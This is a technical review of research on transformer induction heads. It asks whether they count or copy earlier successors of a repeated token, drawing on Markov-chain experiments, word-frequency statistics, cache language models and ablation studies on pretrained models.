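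Models trained on the hierarchical chains learned a different attention pattern. Even with the beginning-of-sequence token available, they gave weight to partial matches as well as exact ones. They beat every rule in the comparison that adds a fixed constant to the counts. They also scored a match on the most recent symbol higher than a match on the older one, which suits chains whose rows depend on the most recent symbol first. The hand-built circuit matched the fully trained models with only two adjustable numbers, the match scores for the two positions, so little else in the trained networks can matter much for this task.

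Longer sequences need larger match scores. The paper's approximate formula for independent chains without a beginning-of-sequence token gives a score of about 2.0 per matching symbol at 64 tokens and about 4.4 at 1,024. If all 25 contexts are equally common, exact matches receive about 43 percent of the attention at 64 tokens and about 91 percent at 1,024.

Some of this evidence comes from models that the experimenters partly set up by hand. They fixed the vector of the beginning-of-sequence token to the neutral value that the construction requires. They also display the weights of a model without that token, whose first-layer heads started out copying from one and two steps back, although training could change them. The ordinary transformers trained on hierarchical chains learned both the copying and the matching steps, so the circuit does not depend on that starting point.

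### Recognising the chain instead of counting

A model can also predict Markov chains well without a counting head if the same chains recur often enough in training. Gibson and colleagues (April 2026) fixed K chains over ten states before training and drew every training sequence from one of them. A model can memorise the K transition matrices, work out which chain produced the current sequence, and predict from the stored matrix. This takes fewer observations than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but it fails on a chain outside the set.

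In Gibson and colleagues' two-layer transformers, the outcome depended on K, the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, the models memorised them. Between about 94 and 7,000, the models first developed a counting head, then gradually replaced it with memorisation if training continued long enough. Above about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the counting head to last indefinitely. They measured the lower boundary directly but extrapolated the upper one from how long the models took to memorise. A second estimate of the upper boundary, based on the fraction of chains memorised, is nearer 5,000.

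The lower boundary depends on whether the model learns the counting circuit or the memorisation circuit faster, since the available memory was the same on both sides of it. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 copies of the model at K = 94 from different random starting points. Some developed a counting head early, while others had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the counting circuit roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by giving the model each chain's identity raised it about tenfold.

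To find out how the models computed their predictions, the researchers traced circuits. They replaced the signal one component sends to another with its average value, one connection at a time, and measured how much the output changed. The models that generalised to new chains contained the expected circuit of a previous-token head and a counting head. Much of the information passed through the first feed-forward layer, which this circuit does not strictly need.

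The models that memorised two-state transitions also had a previous-token head in the first layer, but they did no matching. Their second attention layer spread its weight over the whole sequence and averaged an encoding of each adjacent pair of states:

φ = average over i of λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

Here s_i is the state at position i, λ is the encoding that the first layer computes, and ψ is the computation in the second feed-forward layer. The average φ, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, identifies the chain. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because if it only summed one vector for each of the two states, the average would depend on how often each state occurred but not on the transitions between states. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from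 another, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition matrix.

This second circuit can also estimate transition frequencies for unseen chains. In a reduced model that could not form an induction head, it approximated the counting predictor when the training chains were diverse enough and the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each of the 10 × 10 transitions. So a model can predict the right frequencies without a counting head. The attention pattern distinguishes the two mechanisms, because a counting head attends only to successors of the current state while the pooling circuit attends everywhere.

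### Tasks that one earlier occurrence can solve

Researchers have also trained induction heads on tasks where counting doesn't help. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of 256 characters from a Markov chain over 65 characters, with transition probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. This background chain is the same in every sequence, but a few characters act as triggers. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character (every "a" by "b", for example), and that output changes from one sequence to the next.

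Once a trigger character has appeared in a sequence, the characters that follow its later occurrences are fully predictable. A two-layer transformer predicted more than 99 percent of them correctly when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model got about 55 percent. Attention maps of the two-layer models show a previous-token head followed by an induction head. When the triggers are fixed, the induction head is active only after those characters. When they vary, it is active after any repeated character, and the rest of the model has to determine whether to use its output.

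In-context counting would help little even for the ordinary characters in these sequences. Their successors are random, but the probabilities are the same in every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. When the triggers vary, observing several successors of a character is still useful, because a character with two different successors cannot be a trigger. This requires checking whether the successors agree, not estimating their frequencies.

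Training results hint at which occurrence such a head might use. In a simplified version of the model, the previous-token head learned to work at the first 64 positions much faster than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that attending to the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early, is enough to solve the task. At that stage of training, a head would depend mostly on early occurrences, instead of counting or copying from the latest one. In the running example, it might favour the first B.

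The 2025 paper *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses an even simpler task. The model receives a list of items, each followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must produce its label. Each query has exactly one match, so any rule for combining matches gives the same answer. The paper proves that training a simplified two-layer transformer on this task can change only 19 independent quantities. It also finds that the model learns the task using three of them, one each for the previous-token step, the match and the output. Training with only those three gave nearly the same loss curve.

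The circuit that emerges closely resembles the one from counting tasks. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, trained on a new Markov chain each time, the strength of attention to the previous state and the strength of the match dominate the dynamics. Neither model learned a preference for one match over another. If the item–label model received two identical items with different labels, which never happens in its training, its equations would give them nearly equal scores and it would blend the labels. Copying tasks also don't penalise a very large attention scale, so a head trained on one could amplify a tiny difference between two matches and end up with a single label.

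Success on an easy copying task is also little evidence that a model can estimate frequencies. Akyürek and colleagues trained ten kinds of network on associative recall, in which the model sees pairs of symbols and must supply the partner of a repeated one. With 5,000 training examples, all but one kind learned the task. On the automata, most of the non-transformer networks did worse than simple n-gram counting unless they had very large training sets.

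### Task features that reward counting

The tasks differ mainly in whether earlier matches are followed by different tokens and whether the model could have learned the answer during training.

| Task | Source of each sequence | Successors of a match | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | New matrix | Random draws from one row | Counting all matches |
| Akyürek and colleagues | New automaton | Random draws that depend on a hidden state | Counting after two symbols, as an approximation |
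| D'Angelo and colleagues | New matrix, 25 contexts | Random draws, often only a few | Counting with smoothing |
| Gibson and colleagues | One of K fixed matrices | Random draws from one row | Counting or recognising the chain |
| Bietti and colleagues | Fixed background chain, new trigger outputs | Always the same after a trigger | Copying from any one match |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | New item–label pairs | Only one | Copying it |

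Counting helps only when the successors are random, and the size of the benefit depends on the measure. In a two-state chain with uniformly random rows, copying the latest successor correctly predicts the next state two times in three on average. Always guessing the likelier state, given exact knowledge of the row, is right three times in four, a modest improvement. With ten states, the figures are 18 and 29 percent. The benefit is much larger for a model trained to give accurate probabilities, as the divergences for the two-state case show, and all the Markov-chain experiments trained models this way.

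With a small alphabet, each state occurs often enough in a sequence to provide the observations that counting needs. In a sequence of 200 tokens, each of three states occurs about 67 times on average, and each of Gibson and colleagues' ten states occurs about 26 times in 256 tokens. D'Angelo and colleagues' 64-token sequences typically contain only two or three exact matches, and the heads trained on them already do something other than strict counting.

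Counting also depends on the source staying the same throughout the sequence. In the Markov-chain tasks, the transition matrix never changes within a sequence, so preferring recent matches gives the head no advantage. If the matrix changed halfway through, counts from the first half would make predictions in the second half less accurate, and a head that discounted older matches would do better. None of the six tasks includes such a change.

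The source also has to be unfamiliar for a model to learn to estimate its probabilities from context. Bietti and colleagues' background characters and Gibson and colleagues' smaller sets of chains both have random successors, many repetitions and a stable source, but their models store the probabilities in their weights because the same probabilities recur during training.

The symbols in these chains are interchangeable, which helps explain why the trained heads match tokens exactly. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an idealised form of training preserves the symmetry between symbols if relabelling them leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged and the initial weights are equally symmetric. In their two-layer setup, the second layer can then compare copied symbols only by testing whether they are identical. In a random Markov chain, no two states are more alike than any other two,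 so training on such chains doesn't teach a head to use near-matches.

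## Which rule the statistics of real text reward

The Markov chains that produce counting heads keep one transition matrix for a whole sequence, but in ordinary text some words have the same continuation throughout a document, others have a new one almost every time, and some have a continuation that changes with the subject. How much a language model gains from counting or copying depends on how often each case occurs in its training data.

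### Stable and changing sources

Suppose A is followed by B with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2, drawn independently each time. After enough observations, a head that guesses the most frequent successor always guesses B and is right 80 percent of the time. A head that copies the latest successor guesses B on 80 percent of visits and D on 20 percent, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. On any stable source, guessing the most frequent successor is eventually right as often as the most likely successor occurs. Copying the latest successor is right with probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never larger.

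As with the two-state Markov chains, the gap is wider in the training loss than in accuracy. A model that uses only the latest successor, without knowing in advance which successor is more common, does best by giving the latest one a probability of 0.68. Compared with guessing 50–50, this lowers the loss only about a third as much as knowing the true frequencies would.

Now suppose B has followed A ten times, and then the document changes so that D always follows A. Copying the latest successor is wrong at the first A after the change and right from then on. A majority vote is wrong at the first ten occurrences of A, ties at the eleventh, and is right from the twelfth. If the tie counts as half an error, the majority vote makes 9.5 more errors than copying. On the stable source it gains 0.12 correct guesses over copying per occurrence of A, so it needs about 79 occurrences to make up for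 one such change.

A head can also fall between counting and copying by giving recent occurrences more weight. If each occurrence has 10 percent less weight than the one after it, D overtakes B after five visits to D, and on the stable source the successor with the most weight is still correct close to 80 percent of the time. Halving the weight at each step back is too steep, because the latest successor then always has the most weight.

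### Names, rare words and "the"

The rules make the same prediction when a rare word appears for the second time, since only one token has followed it so far. They also match inside a name that the tokenizer splits into fragments, because the fragments always come in the same order.

The rules differ most for common words. In a hospital report of a thousand words, "the" might occur 60 times, before dozens of different words. Suppose that one noun follows it 10 percent of the time, nine others 5 percent each, and a further 45 words 1 percent each. Counting, which predicts the most frequent successor, is then right 10 percent of the time, and copying the latest successor is right 3.7 percent of the time. The rest of the sentence is a much better guide than either rule. After "the patient went back to the", the next word is probably "ward", even if "surgeon" follows "the" most often in the report.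 The model has also learned from its training data what tends to follow "the", so counting successors adds only what is specific to this document.

The table compares the rules on each kind of source. The selective copier here uses the single earlier occurrence whose preceding word also matches.

| Source | Most frequent successor | Latest successor | Selective copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% right | 68% right | 68% right |
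| B ten times, then always D | Right from the 12th visit after the change | Right from the 2nd | Depends on whether the preceding word changes too |
| Successor fixed by the preceding word, two equally likely cases | 50% right | 50% right | 100% right once both cases have appeared |
| Many successors, as after "the" | 10% right | 3.7% right | Depends on how much the preceding word reveals |
| One earlier occurrence, or always the same successor | Same guess | Same guess | Same guess |

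These are calculations on invented sources. Which rows matter most in training depends on how often repeated tokens in real text keep their successors.

### Repeated pairs in training data

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, come closest to measuring this. They describe a window of text by two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the window. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by a token that has followed them before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by a new token and the last F by nothing, so reliability is 0.5.

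A pair counts as repeated if it occurred anywhere earlier in the window, so reliability is an upper limit on how often a head that promotes earlier successors can be right, whichever rule it follows. Suppose the successors of A alternate between B and C. After the first two visits, every successor of A has followed it before, so reliability at A approaches 1 as the text gets longer. But predicting the latest successor is always wrong, and a majority vote at best produces a tie. A head that also matches the token before A is right from the fourth visit on.

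Aoyama and colleagues computed frequency and reliability for English web text in windows of 4 to 2,048 tokens. Both rise with window length, though the rise in reliability slows. Models trained on 32-token windows developed weak induction heads or none, so the researchers suspect that heads begin to form at a frequency between 0.1 and 0.2 and a reliability between 0.1 and 0.15. If 32-token windows are near that threshold, about 85 to 90 percent of the repeated tokens in them are followed by a different token than before. Splitting words into fragments also inflates the number of repeated pairs, as they point out, so reliability between whole words may be lower still.

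To test whether repetition causes induction heads to form, the group trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters many times, on a billion tokens each time. One series used natural text. Adding or deleting repeated pairs would break the syntax, so they varied the share of training windows with at least one repeated pair by choosing which windows to use. No induction heads formed when the share was 30 percent, and above that the heads grew stronger as the share rose.

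A second series gave finer control. The researchers built a transition matrix from the pair frequencies of the web text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled 64-token windows from it. They imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each window. After training 60 models on different combinations, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary between the settings that produced induction heads and those that did not:

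reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

To reach an attention score of 0.5, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.16 when the frequency is 0.9, about 0.37 when it is 0.1, and about 0.89 when it is 0.01. Weaker heads appear at somewhat lower reliabilities. Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency in the fit. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads.

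The boundary lies above the values suggested for natural text. At a frequency of 0.2, it requires a reliability of about 0.29, roughly double the suspected threshold. One possible reason is that the sampling procedure applies the same rates to every token, whereas in real text the rates can vary between tokens. If a tenth of the repeated tokens belonged to names and were followed by the same token as before 90 percent of the time, and the rest were 7 percent of the time, the average would be about 0.15, but the names alone might be enough for an induction head to form. The paper does not establish how much words differ in this respect.

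In a third series, the group replaced the natural matrix with artificial ones. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no head scored well on attention, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed partial induction. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary, induction heads formed with only one type of matrix, in which tokens fell into groups with similar successors and a few tokens were very common while most were rare. Both are features of natural language that the Markov chains in most toy models lack.

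None of these experiments examined how the heads combine several matches. The researchers scored each head with the repeated-token test, which counting and copying heads pass equally well. The sampled training data would not have settled the question either. The first half of each window contains no repeated tokens, so each token has at most one earlier successor when the second half begins, and only 32 positions remain to add more. When the procedure repeats a pair, it chooses among the token's earlier successors by their probabilities in the web text, ignoring how recently or how often each has appeared in the window. A model could learn these probabilities during training, so neither recency nor an exact count would help it much. The study is good evidence that induction heads need earlier successors to be informative, but it doesn't show whether they count those successors or copy the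 latest one.

### Burstiness

Older work on word statistics shows how much words differ in their tendency to repeat. Linguists call a word bursty if, once it has appeared in a document, it is more likely to appear again than its overall frequency implies. Church measured this in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000) by splitting Associated Press news stories in half and checking whether words from the first half came back in the second. In 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half of about 1.5 percent of all stories, but in the second half of 56 percent of stories where it had appeared in the first.

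"Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in that year's stories, but "Kennedy" appeared again in 27 percent of cases and "except" in 5 percent. The surname "Noriega" appeared again in 71 percent of cases and the first name "John" in 18 percent. A word's content had a large effect on whether it appeared again, and how common it was had almost none.

This supports the suspicion that uniform repetition rates are unrealistic, although Church counted single words, not pairs. It also suggests that the words that repeat most are often names and technical terms, which tend to be followed by the same word each time, so the rules agree.

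Burstiness alone is no reason to favour recent occurrences. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) attributes burstiness to differences between documents. Each text uses a word at its own rate, and seeing the word once is evidence that the rate in this text is high. If the rate stays constant within the document, every earlier occurrence is equally informative, and a head should count them all.

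*Beyond word frequency* (2009) supports the opposite conclusion. It compares "theory" and "also", which each appear about once every 820 words on average. The gaps between uses of "also" look almost exactly as they would if the word appeared at random. "Theory" comes in clusters with long gaps between them, and in the paper's model the probability of using a word falls steadily with the time since its last use. For words like "theory", a recent occurrence is therefore a stronger sign than an old one that the word will appear again.

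### Cache language models

Speech-recognition researchers used these regularities long before transformers. Their standard tool was the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the one or two words before it, using frequencies from a large corpus. A cache language model adds a component that raises the probability of words the document has recently used. *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, by Kuhn and De Mori (1990), is the usual reference. In the simplest version, the cache probability of a word is its number of occurrences among the last K words, divided by K. The model mixes this with the n-gram prediction:

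P(word) = λ × P_cache(word) + (1 − λ) × P_n-gram(word)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of the cache.

Clarkson and Robinson, in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache* (1997), tested recency weighting against plain counts. They thought it implausible that a word from long ago should matter as much as one from the last sentence, so they also built a cache in which an occurrence d words back has weight e^(−αd). They trained on 90 percent of the British National Corpus, which contains 100 million words of speech and writing, and measured perplexity on the rest. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

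| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| N-gram model alone | 165.52 |
| With plain cache, last 50 words | 152.59 |
| With plain cache, last 500 words | 144.73 |
| With plain cache, last 2,000 words | 145.56 |
| With decaying cache, α = 0.005 | 141.75 |

A cache that gives recent words more weight predicts real text slightly better than a plain cache. Measured in log probability, the best plain cache achieves about 87 percent of the decaying cache's improvement. The best decay rate is slow, with an occurrence losing half its weight after 139 words. The cache's effective sample size, measured as it is for attention weights, is about 400 words.

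Carrying this over to induction heads is risky, because the cache tracks how often words recur in general, whereas an induction head tracks what follows one particular token. Still, the same decay rate would affect common and rare tokens differently. If "the" occurs every 17 words, each occurrence has 92 percent of the weight of the next, which is close to counting. If "Dr" occurs every 140 words, each occurrence has half the weight of the next, so the name after the latest "Dr" is always the top guess. A fixed decay rate could therefore produce something like counting for common words and something closer to copying for rarer ones.

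Favoring recent words also has limits at short range. According to *Methods to integrate a language model with semantic information* (2008), a word is usually most likely to recur 15 to 20 words after its last use, and the paper's cache gives the most weight to words 20 positions back.

Some caches come closer to induction heads because they depend on the preceding words. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) describes one that counts which words followed earlier occurrences of the current two words in the same document, then mixes the result with the static model. The cache's influence grows with the length of the document, on the assumption that more data makes the counts more useful. It is an n-gram head written as a formula, and it treats old and recent occurrences equally.

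Grave and colleagues built a version for neural language models in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016). Their cache stores each word of the recent text together with the network's internal state just before that word appeared. To predict the next word, it compares the current state with every stored one and gives more weight to words that followed similar states. A word that followed several similar states gets weight from each of them, so the method both counts and selects by context. *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (2018) gives an example from a Wikipedia article about the Chinese poet Du Fu, where such a cache assigns "Fu" a much higher probability after "Du" than a plain cache does.

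*Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (2017) describes a related model that can choose whether to use a cache. The paper reports that this model relies on the cache for proper nouns and for very frequent words such as "the" and "of", which are nearly always in it, but seldom for numbers or for ordinary content words such as "sounds".

Memory researchers studied the same regularities in the environment. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) found that in *New York Times* text, parents' speech to children and e-mail, the chance that an item is needed again depends on both how often and how recently it has appeared. A follow-up, *Recency and Context*, adds the similarity of the current context to earlier ones. Its theory treats recency and context as independent, which four experiments on human memory contradicted. An attention score that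 adds a match term to a distance term makes a comparable assumption, because the softmax turns the sum into a product of two weights. Word-recurrence data cannot show whether the independence assumption holds for the successors of a repeated token in text.

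## Pretrained language models tested on designed sequences

Word statistics can only suggest which rule training should reward. To find out which rule a trained model follows, researchers have given pretrained language models artificial sequences in which one token appears several times, followed by different tokens. They record where the heads attend and what the model predicts, then switch heads off to see what changes.

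### The same tokens in different orders

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Saanum and colleagues arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders, called chunks, and repeated the chunks in a shuffled sequence. With the tokens a, b and c, the chunks might be a b c, b c a and c b a. The token c is followed by a in the second chunk and by b in the third, so its correct successor depends on the surrounding chunk. The main experiments repeated each of four eight-token chunks eight times, for 256 tokens in all. A harder version grouped shorter chunks into larger blocks, so the model also had to learn which chunk follows which.

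The researchers tested three models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict the sequences accurately from context, although the random tokens did not resemble ordinary text.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers first selected induction heads with the usual repeated-token test, then measured how often each one attended to a successor in an earlier copy of the same chunk. For the harder version, they scored only the predictable steps from one chunk to the next and counted only attention to earlier copies of the same block.

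The selected heads were either static or adaptive. Static heads, in earlier layers, attended to successors regardless of chunk. Adaptive heads, in later layers, increasingly attended to the successor from the right chunk as the sequence went on. The researchers also found adaptive heads in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

When the researchers ablated all the induction heads by setting their outputs to zero, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models predicted no better than chance. The largest stayed above chance but was much less accurate than before. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The models therefore need their induction heads to do the task well, but because the researchers ablated static and adaptive heads together, this test doesn't separate their contributions.

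An adaptive head need not recognise a chunk as a unit. In a random order of eight tokens, one given token directly precedes another with probability 1/8, so a pair of neighbouring tokens in one chunk has about a two in three chance of appearing in none of the other three chunks. Matching the last two tokens, as the n-gram heads of Akyürek and colleagues do, would therefore often be enough.

Matching more tokens doesn't help with the paper's natural-language prompts. In one, the writer visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, then visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate bridge. After seeing the Alamo, the writer realises how much they liked "San", where the text ends. The word before "San" is different each time. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 19-3 (head 3 of layer 19, numbering from zero) attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2-3, a static head, attended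 about equally to both. Head 19-3 must be using something broader than the preceding word, such as the mention of the Alamo.

### Removing the context from an adaptive head

The same researchers looked for the source of the context information by training a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the one before it. For several heads, the classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time. One of these, head 13-4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends one token back, like any previous-token head. Another, head 14-8, attends to several preceding tokens.

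They then ablated head 13-4 and examined head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. Averaged over 84 sequences, 14-3 still attended mainly to successors but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right chunk. If 13-4 supplied only the identity of the previous token, 14-3 should have stopped finding successors.

They attribute it to a chain of previous-token heads, like the pair Akyürek and colleagues found in their trained model. This chain lets head 13-4 pass on context from two or more steps back. Other previous-token heads presumably still supply the immediate predecessor, which would explain why the basic match survived.

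In the two-head circuit, this amounts to removing the score bonus for a longer match, which leaves a counting head. A single head could then select or count, depending on the information from earlier heads. The experiment doesn't establish that 14-3 counted after the ablation, because the reported measures cover only its attention to successors in general and to successors from the right chunk, not how it divided its attention among the successors.

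The researchers also ablated every head whose output identified the chunk with more than 85 percent accuracy. Predictions became much worse, and the induction heads attended to the right successors less often. Ablating random heads did far less damage. The result is weaker evidence about context in particular, because the ablated group can include previous-token heads that the basic match depends on.

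### Whether static heads count

A counting head would attend evenly to the successors, and the paper's example of a static head has a broad, unfocused attention pattern. However, the experiments did not test for counting, and most of the scores fit other rules just as well.

The main score measures attention to chunks of the same kind as the current one. Each chunk contains every token once, so the latest earlier occurrence of a token is always in the preceding chunk. Seven of the other 31 chunks in a sequence are of the same kind as the current one, so a head that copies from the latest occurrence would attend to the right kind 7/31 of the time, or about 23 percent. A counting head would, on average, put the same share of its attention there, so a head that scores at this level could be either.

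The researchers also didn't vary successor counts separately from context. Every chunk appears eight times, so by the end of the sequence a token's successors have appeared equally often, unless two chunks happen to contain the same pair. Equal attention to two successors that have each appeared eight times doesn't show whether a head would give one of them twice the attention if it had appeared twice as often. Shuffling makes the counts uneven partway through a sequence, but the paper doesn't compare attention with these counts.

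The appendix has the same limits. It lists 16 natural-language prompts, each in two versions with the competing examples in opposite orders. Averaged over the 32 cases, adaptive heads attended more to the correct word, and static heads showed no such preference. Because the order is balanced, a head that always chose the latest occurrence would also show no preference on average. Ruling this out requires results from individual prompts. The San Antonio example rules it out for head 2-3, which divided its attention between an earlier and a later occurrence.

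In two of the 16 prompts, one continuation appears more often than the other. One prompt mentions Bad Tölz twice and Bad Homburg once before ending in "Bad", and the other mentions a backhand twice and a backspin once before ending in "back". In both cases, a counting head would put two thirds of its successor attention on the more frequent continuation, which is the wrong answer. Averages over all 32 cases would hide this. The evidence on static heads is consistent with counting but doesn't show that attention grows with the number of occurrences.

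### When position varies and frequency does not

A more direct approach is to give one token many different successors. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated a random token 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 times, following each occurrence with a stretch of random tokens, usually ten, and ending the prompt with the repeated token. They measured the model's probability for each earlier successor and averaged it over 5,000 prompts so that the identity of the tokens did not matter. Counting gives every successor the same probability, while copying from the latest occurrence raises only the probability of the last successor.

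The group tested four transformers (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) and three models that rely mainly on a running summary of the text instead of attention over all of it. In all seven, the probability peaked at the successors of the repeated token, but the peaks differed in height. Mistral's peaks were highest for late occurrences, while those of Falcon-Mamba, one of the models with a running summary, were highest for early ones. Gemma's were highest for middle occurrences when there were few repeats and for later ones when there were many. Neither strict counting nor latest-occurrence copying predicts these differences.

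The averages don't show how a model treats a single prompt. A model that spreads its predictions over all the successors in every prompt can have the same average as a model that copies one successor per prompt, from an occurrence that varies between prompts. Attention weights in individual prompts could distinguish the two, but the experiment recorded only output probabilities.

Of these studies, this one comes nearest to a direct test, but it varies only how recently each successor appeared, since each appears about once. None of the studies, including the graph and word-copying studies of 2025 and 2026, varies frequency and recency separately. Sequences like the running example would vary the two separately.

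Bajaj and colleagues also tested selection by context. They placed five short episodes in a long random text. Each episode had its own cue token, a token shared by all five, and its own target token. The prompt ended with one episode's cue and the shared token, so its last two tokens matched that episode and only its last token matched the other four. Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Recurrent-Gemma usually gave the highest probability to the right target, with smaller peaks at the other targets. Most of these models also gave the right target a higher probability when its episode was nearer the end. A score that adds a match term to a distance term would produce both effects.

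When the researchers ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, the models often spread probability more evenly over the five targets. In the simpler experiment, ablating induction heads lowered the successors' average probability more than ablating random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons, although most of the differences were tiny.

### One repetition and repeated lists

Part of the preference for late occurrences may be unrelated to induction. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, an April 2026 paper from the same group, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the four transformers on 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at position 250. The repeated word has only one earlier occurrence, so the experiment cannot separate counting from copying. Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave slightly higher probabilities to words near the end of the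 list, even though those words had no connection to the repeated word.

A single repetition also triggers copying only weakly. In five of the eight model versions, the most probable next word was the one that had followed the repeated word's first occurrence. Among the base models, its probability ranged from 0.06 percent in Mistral to 7 percent in Gemma, compared with 0.2 percent if the probability were spread evenly over 500 words. Llama's predictions were nearly flat, and base Mistral was most likely to predict the repeated word again.

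Instruction-tuned Mistral gave the right successor a probability of about 4 percent. Ablating the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced it to 1.4 percent, and ablating 100 random heads raised it to 6.9 percent. The researchers suggest that some other heads work against copying. The pattern was less clear in base Gemma, where ablating 100 random heads also reduced the probability, from 7.1 to 0.5 percent.

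Another task in the paper is relevant to counting, although the researchers designed it to test recall. The model sees lists of 14 letters drawn from 25, with no letter repeated within a list. Each of the first nine lists is followed by a copy, and the model has to copy the tenth. Any given letter appears in about five of the first nine lists and again in their copies, so it has about ten earlier occurrences with outdated successors and one with the right successor.

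A head that counted over one-token matches would put only about 9 percent of its attention on the right letter. It would put twice as much on each outdated successor, because each appeared in both a list and its copy. But Llama and Qwen predicted the correct next letter with a probability of at least 0.97. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this probability to 0.28 in instruction-tuned Llama, compared with 0.90 after ablating 50 random heads.

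One-token counting cannot explain this performance by itself. Copying from the latest occurrence would succeed, because the latest occurrence is always the right one here. Matching the last few letters would usually succeed too, because a given pair of neighbouring letters has only about a 20 percent chance of occurring in one of the nine earlier lists. The results do not show which of these two methods the models use.

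### Attention around a match

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied attention scores instead of predictions. They gave GPT-2 small a random sequence twice and averaged each induction head's scores by lag, the distance from the earlier occurrence of the current token. Tokens within two steps of that occurrence scored higher on average than tokens four or more steps away, and tokens after it scored higher than tokens before it.

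People show a similar pattern when they recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list, more often one that came later. The researchers compared the heads with a model of human memory in which each item is stored with a slowly changing context:

context after item i = ρ × context after item i − 1 + β × input from item i

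The parameter β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps its length constant. Neighbouring items share much of their context, so recalling one also brings back the items near it. Across 12 language models, the memory model fitted the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters.

In this study, a short lag means that a token is close to the match, not that the match is recent. Each token had only one earlier occurrence, so no head had both a recent and an older match to attend to. The result does suggest that a head with several matches might give some weight to the tokens around each match as well as to its successor. These scores are taken before the softmax exponential, which reduces this effect. In the 500-word lists, the models' predictions rose sharply only at the successor or at the repeated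 word itself.

### Random walks over a grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) brought pretrained models closer to the Markov-chain setting in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and generated text by a random walk that moves at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right. The walk is a Markov chain over 16 states, with a transition matrix that the model has not seen. Corner words have two equally likely successors, other edge words have three and inner words have four. In a walk of 1,400 words, each of the 48 possible transitions occurs about 29 times on average.

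The researchers measure accuracy as the total probability the model gives to all valid neighbours of the current word. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reaches about 0.9 after roughly 1,000 words. This measure can't distinguish the rules this report compares, because a model that divides its probability evenly over four neighbours and a model that puts all of it on the word that most recently followed the current one both score 1. Comparing each neighbour's probability with its count would distinguish them, but the main results of the graph studies don't include this comparison.

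Researchers disagree about whether the model in these experiments copies transitions or infers the whole grid. Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they vary most. With enough context, the 16 points form a grid. They conclude that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph, which enables it to predict valid neighbours.

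They also tested a simple copying explanation, in which the model predicts perfectly once the current word has appeared before. With n words, the probability that a given word has appeared in a context of length l is approximately

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a grid of 25 words, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.87 after 50 words. Llama's accuracy rises much more slowly and then speeds up, so the researchers reject copying by induction heads as the explanation. But the formula assumes a perfect copier, and on the 500-word lists pretrained models respond weakly to a single repetition. A slow start is therefore compatible with induction heads that need several matches to have much effect.

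*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) tested the copying account by ablation. Ransome followed with a replication in a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (March 2026). Chance accuracy on the grid is about 0.19.

| What the researcher ablated | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.90 | ICLR Blogposts |
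| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | ICLR Blogposts |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | ICLR Blogposts |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | ICLR Blogposts |
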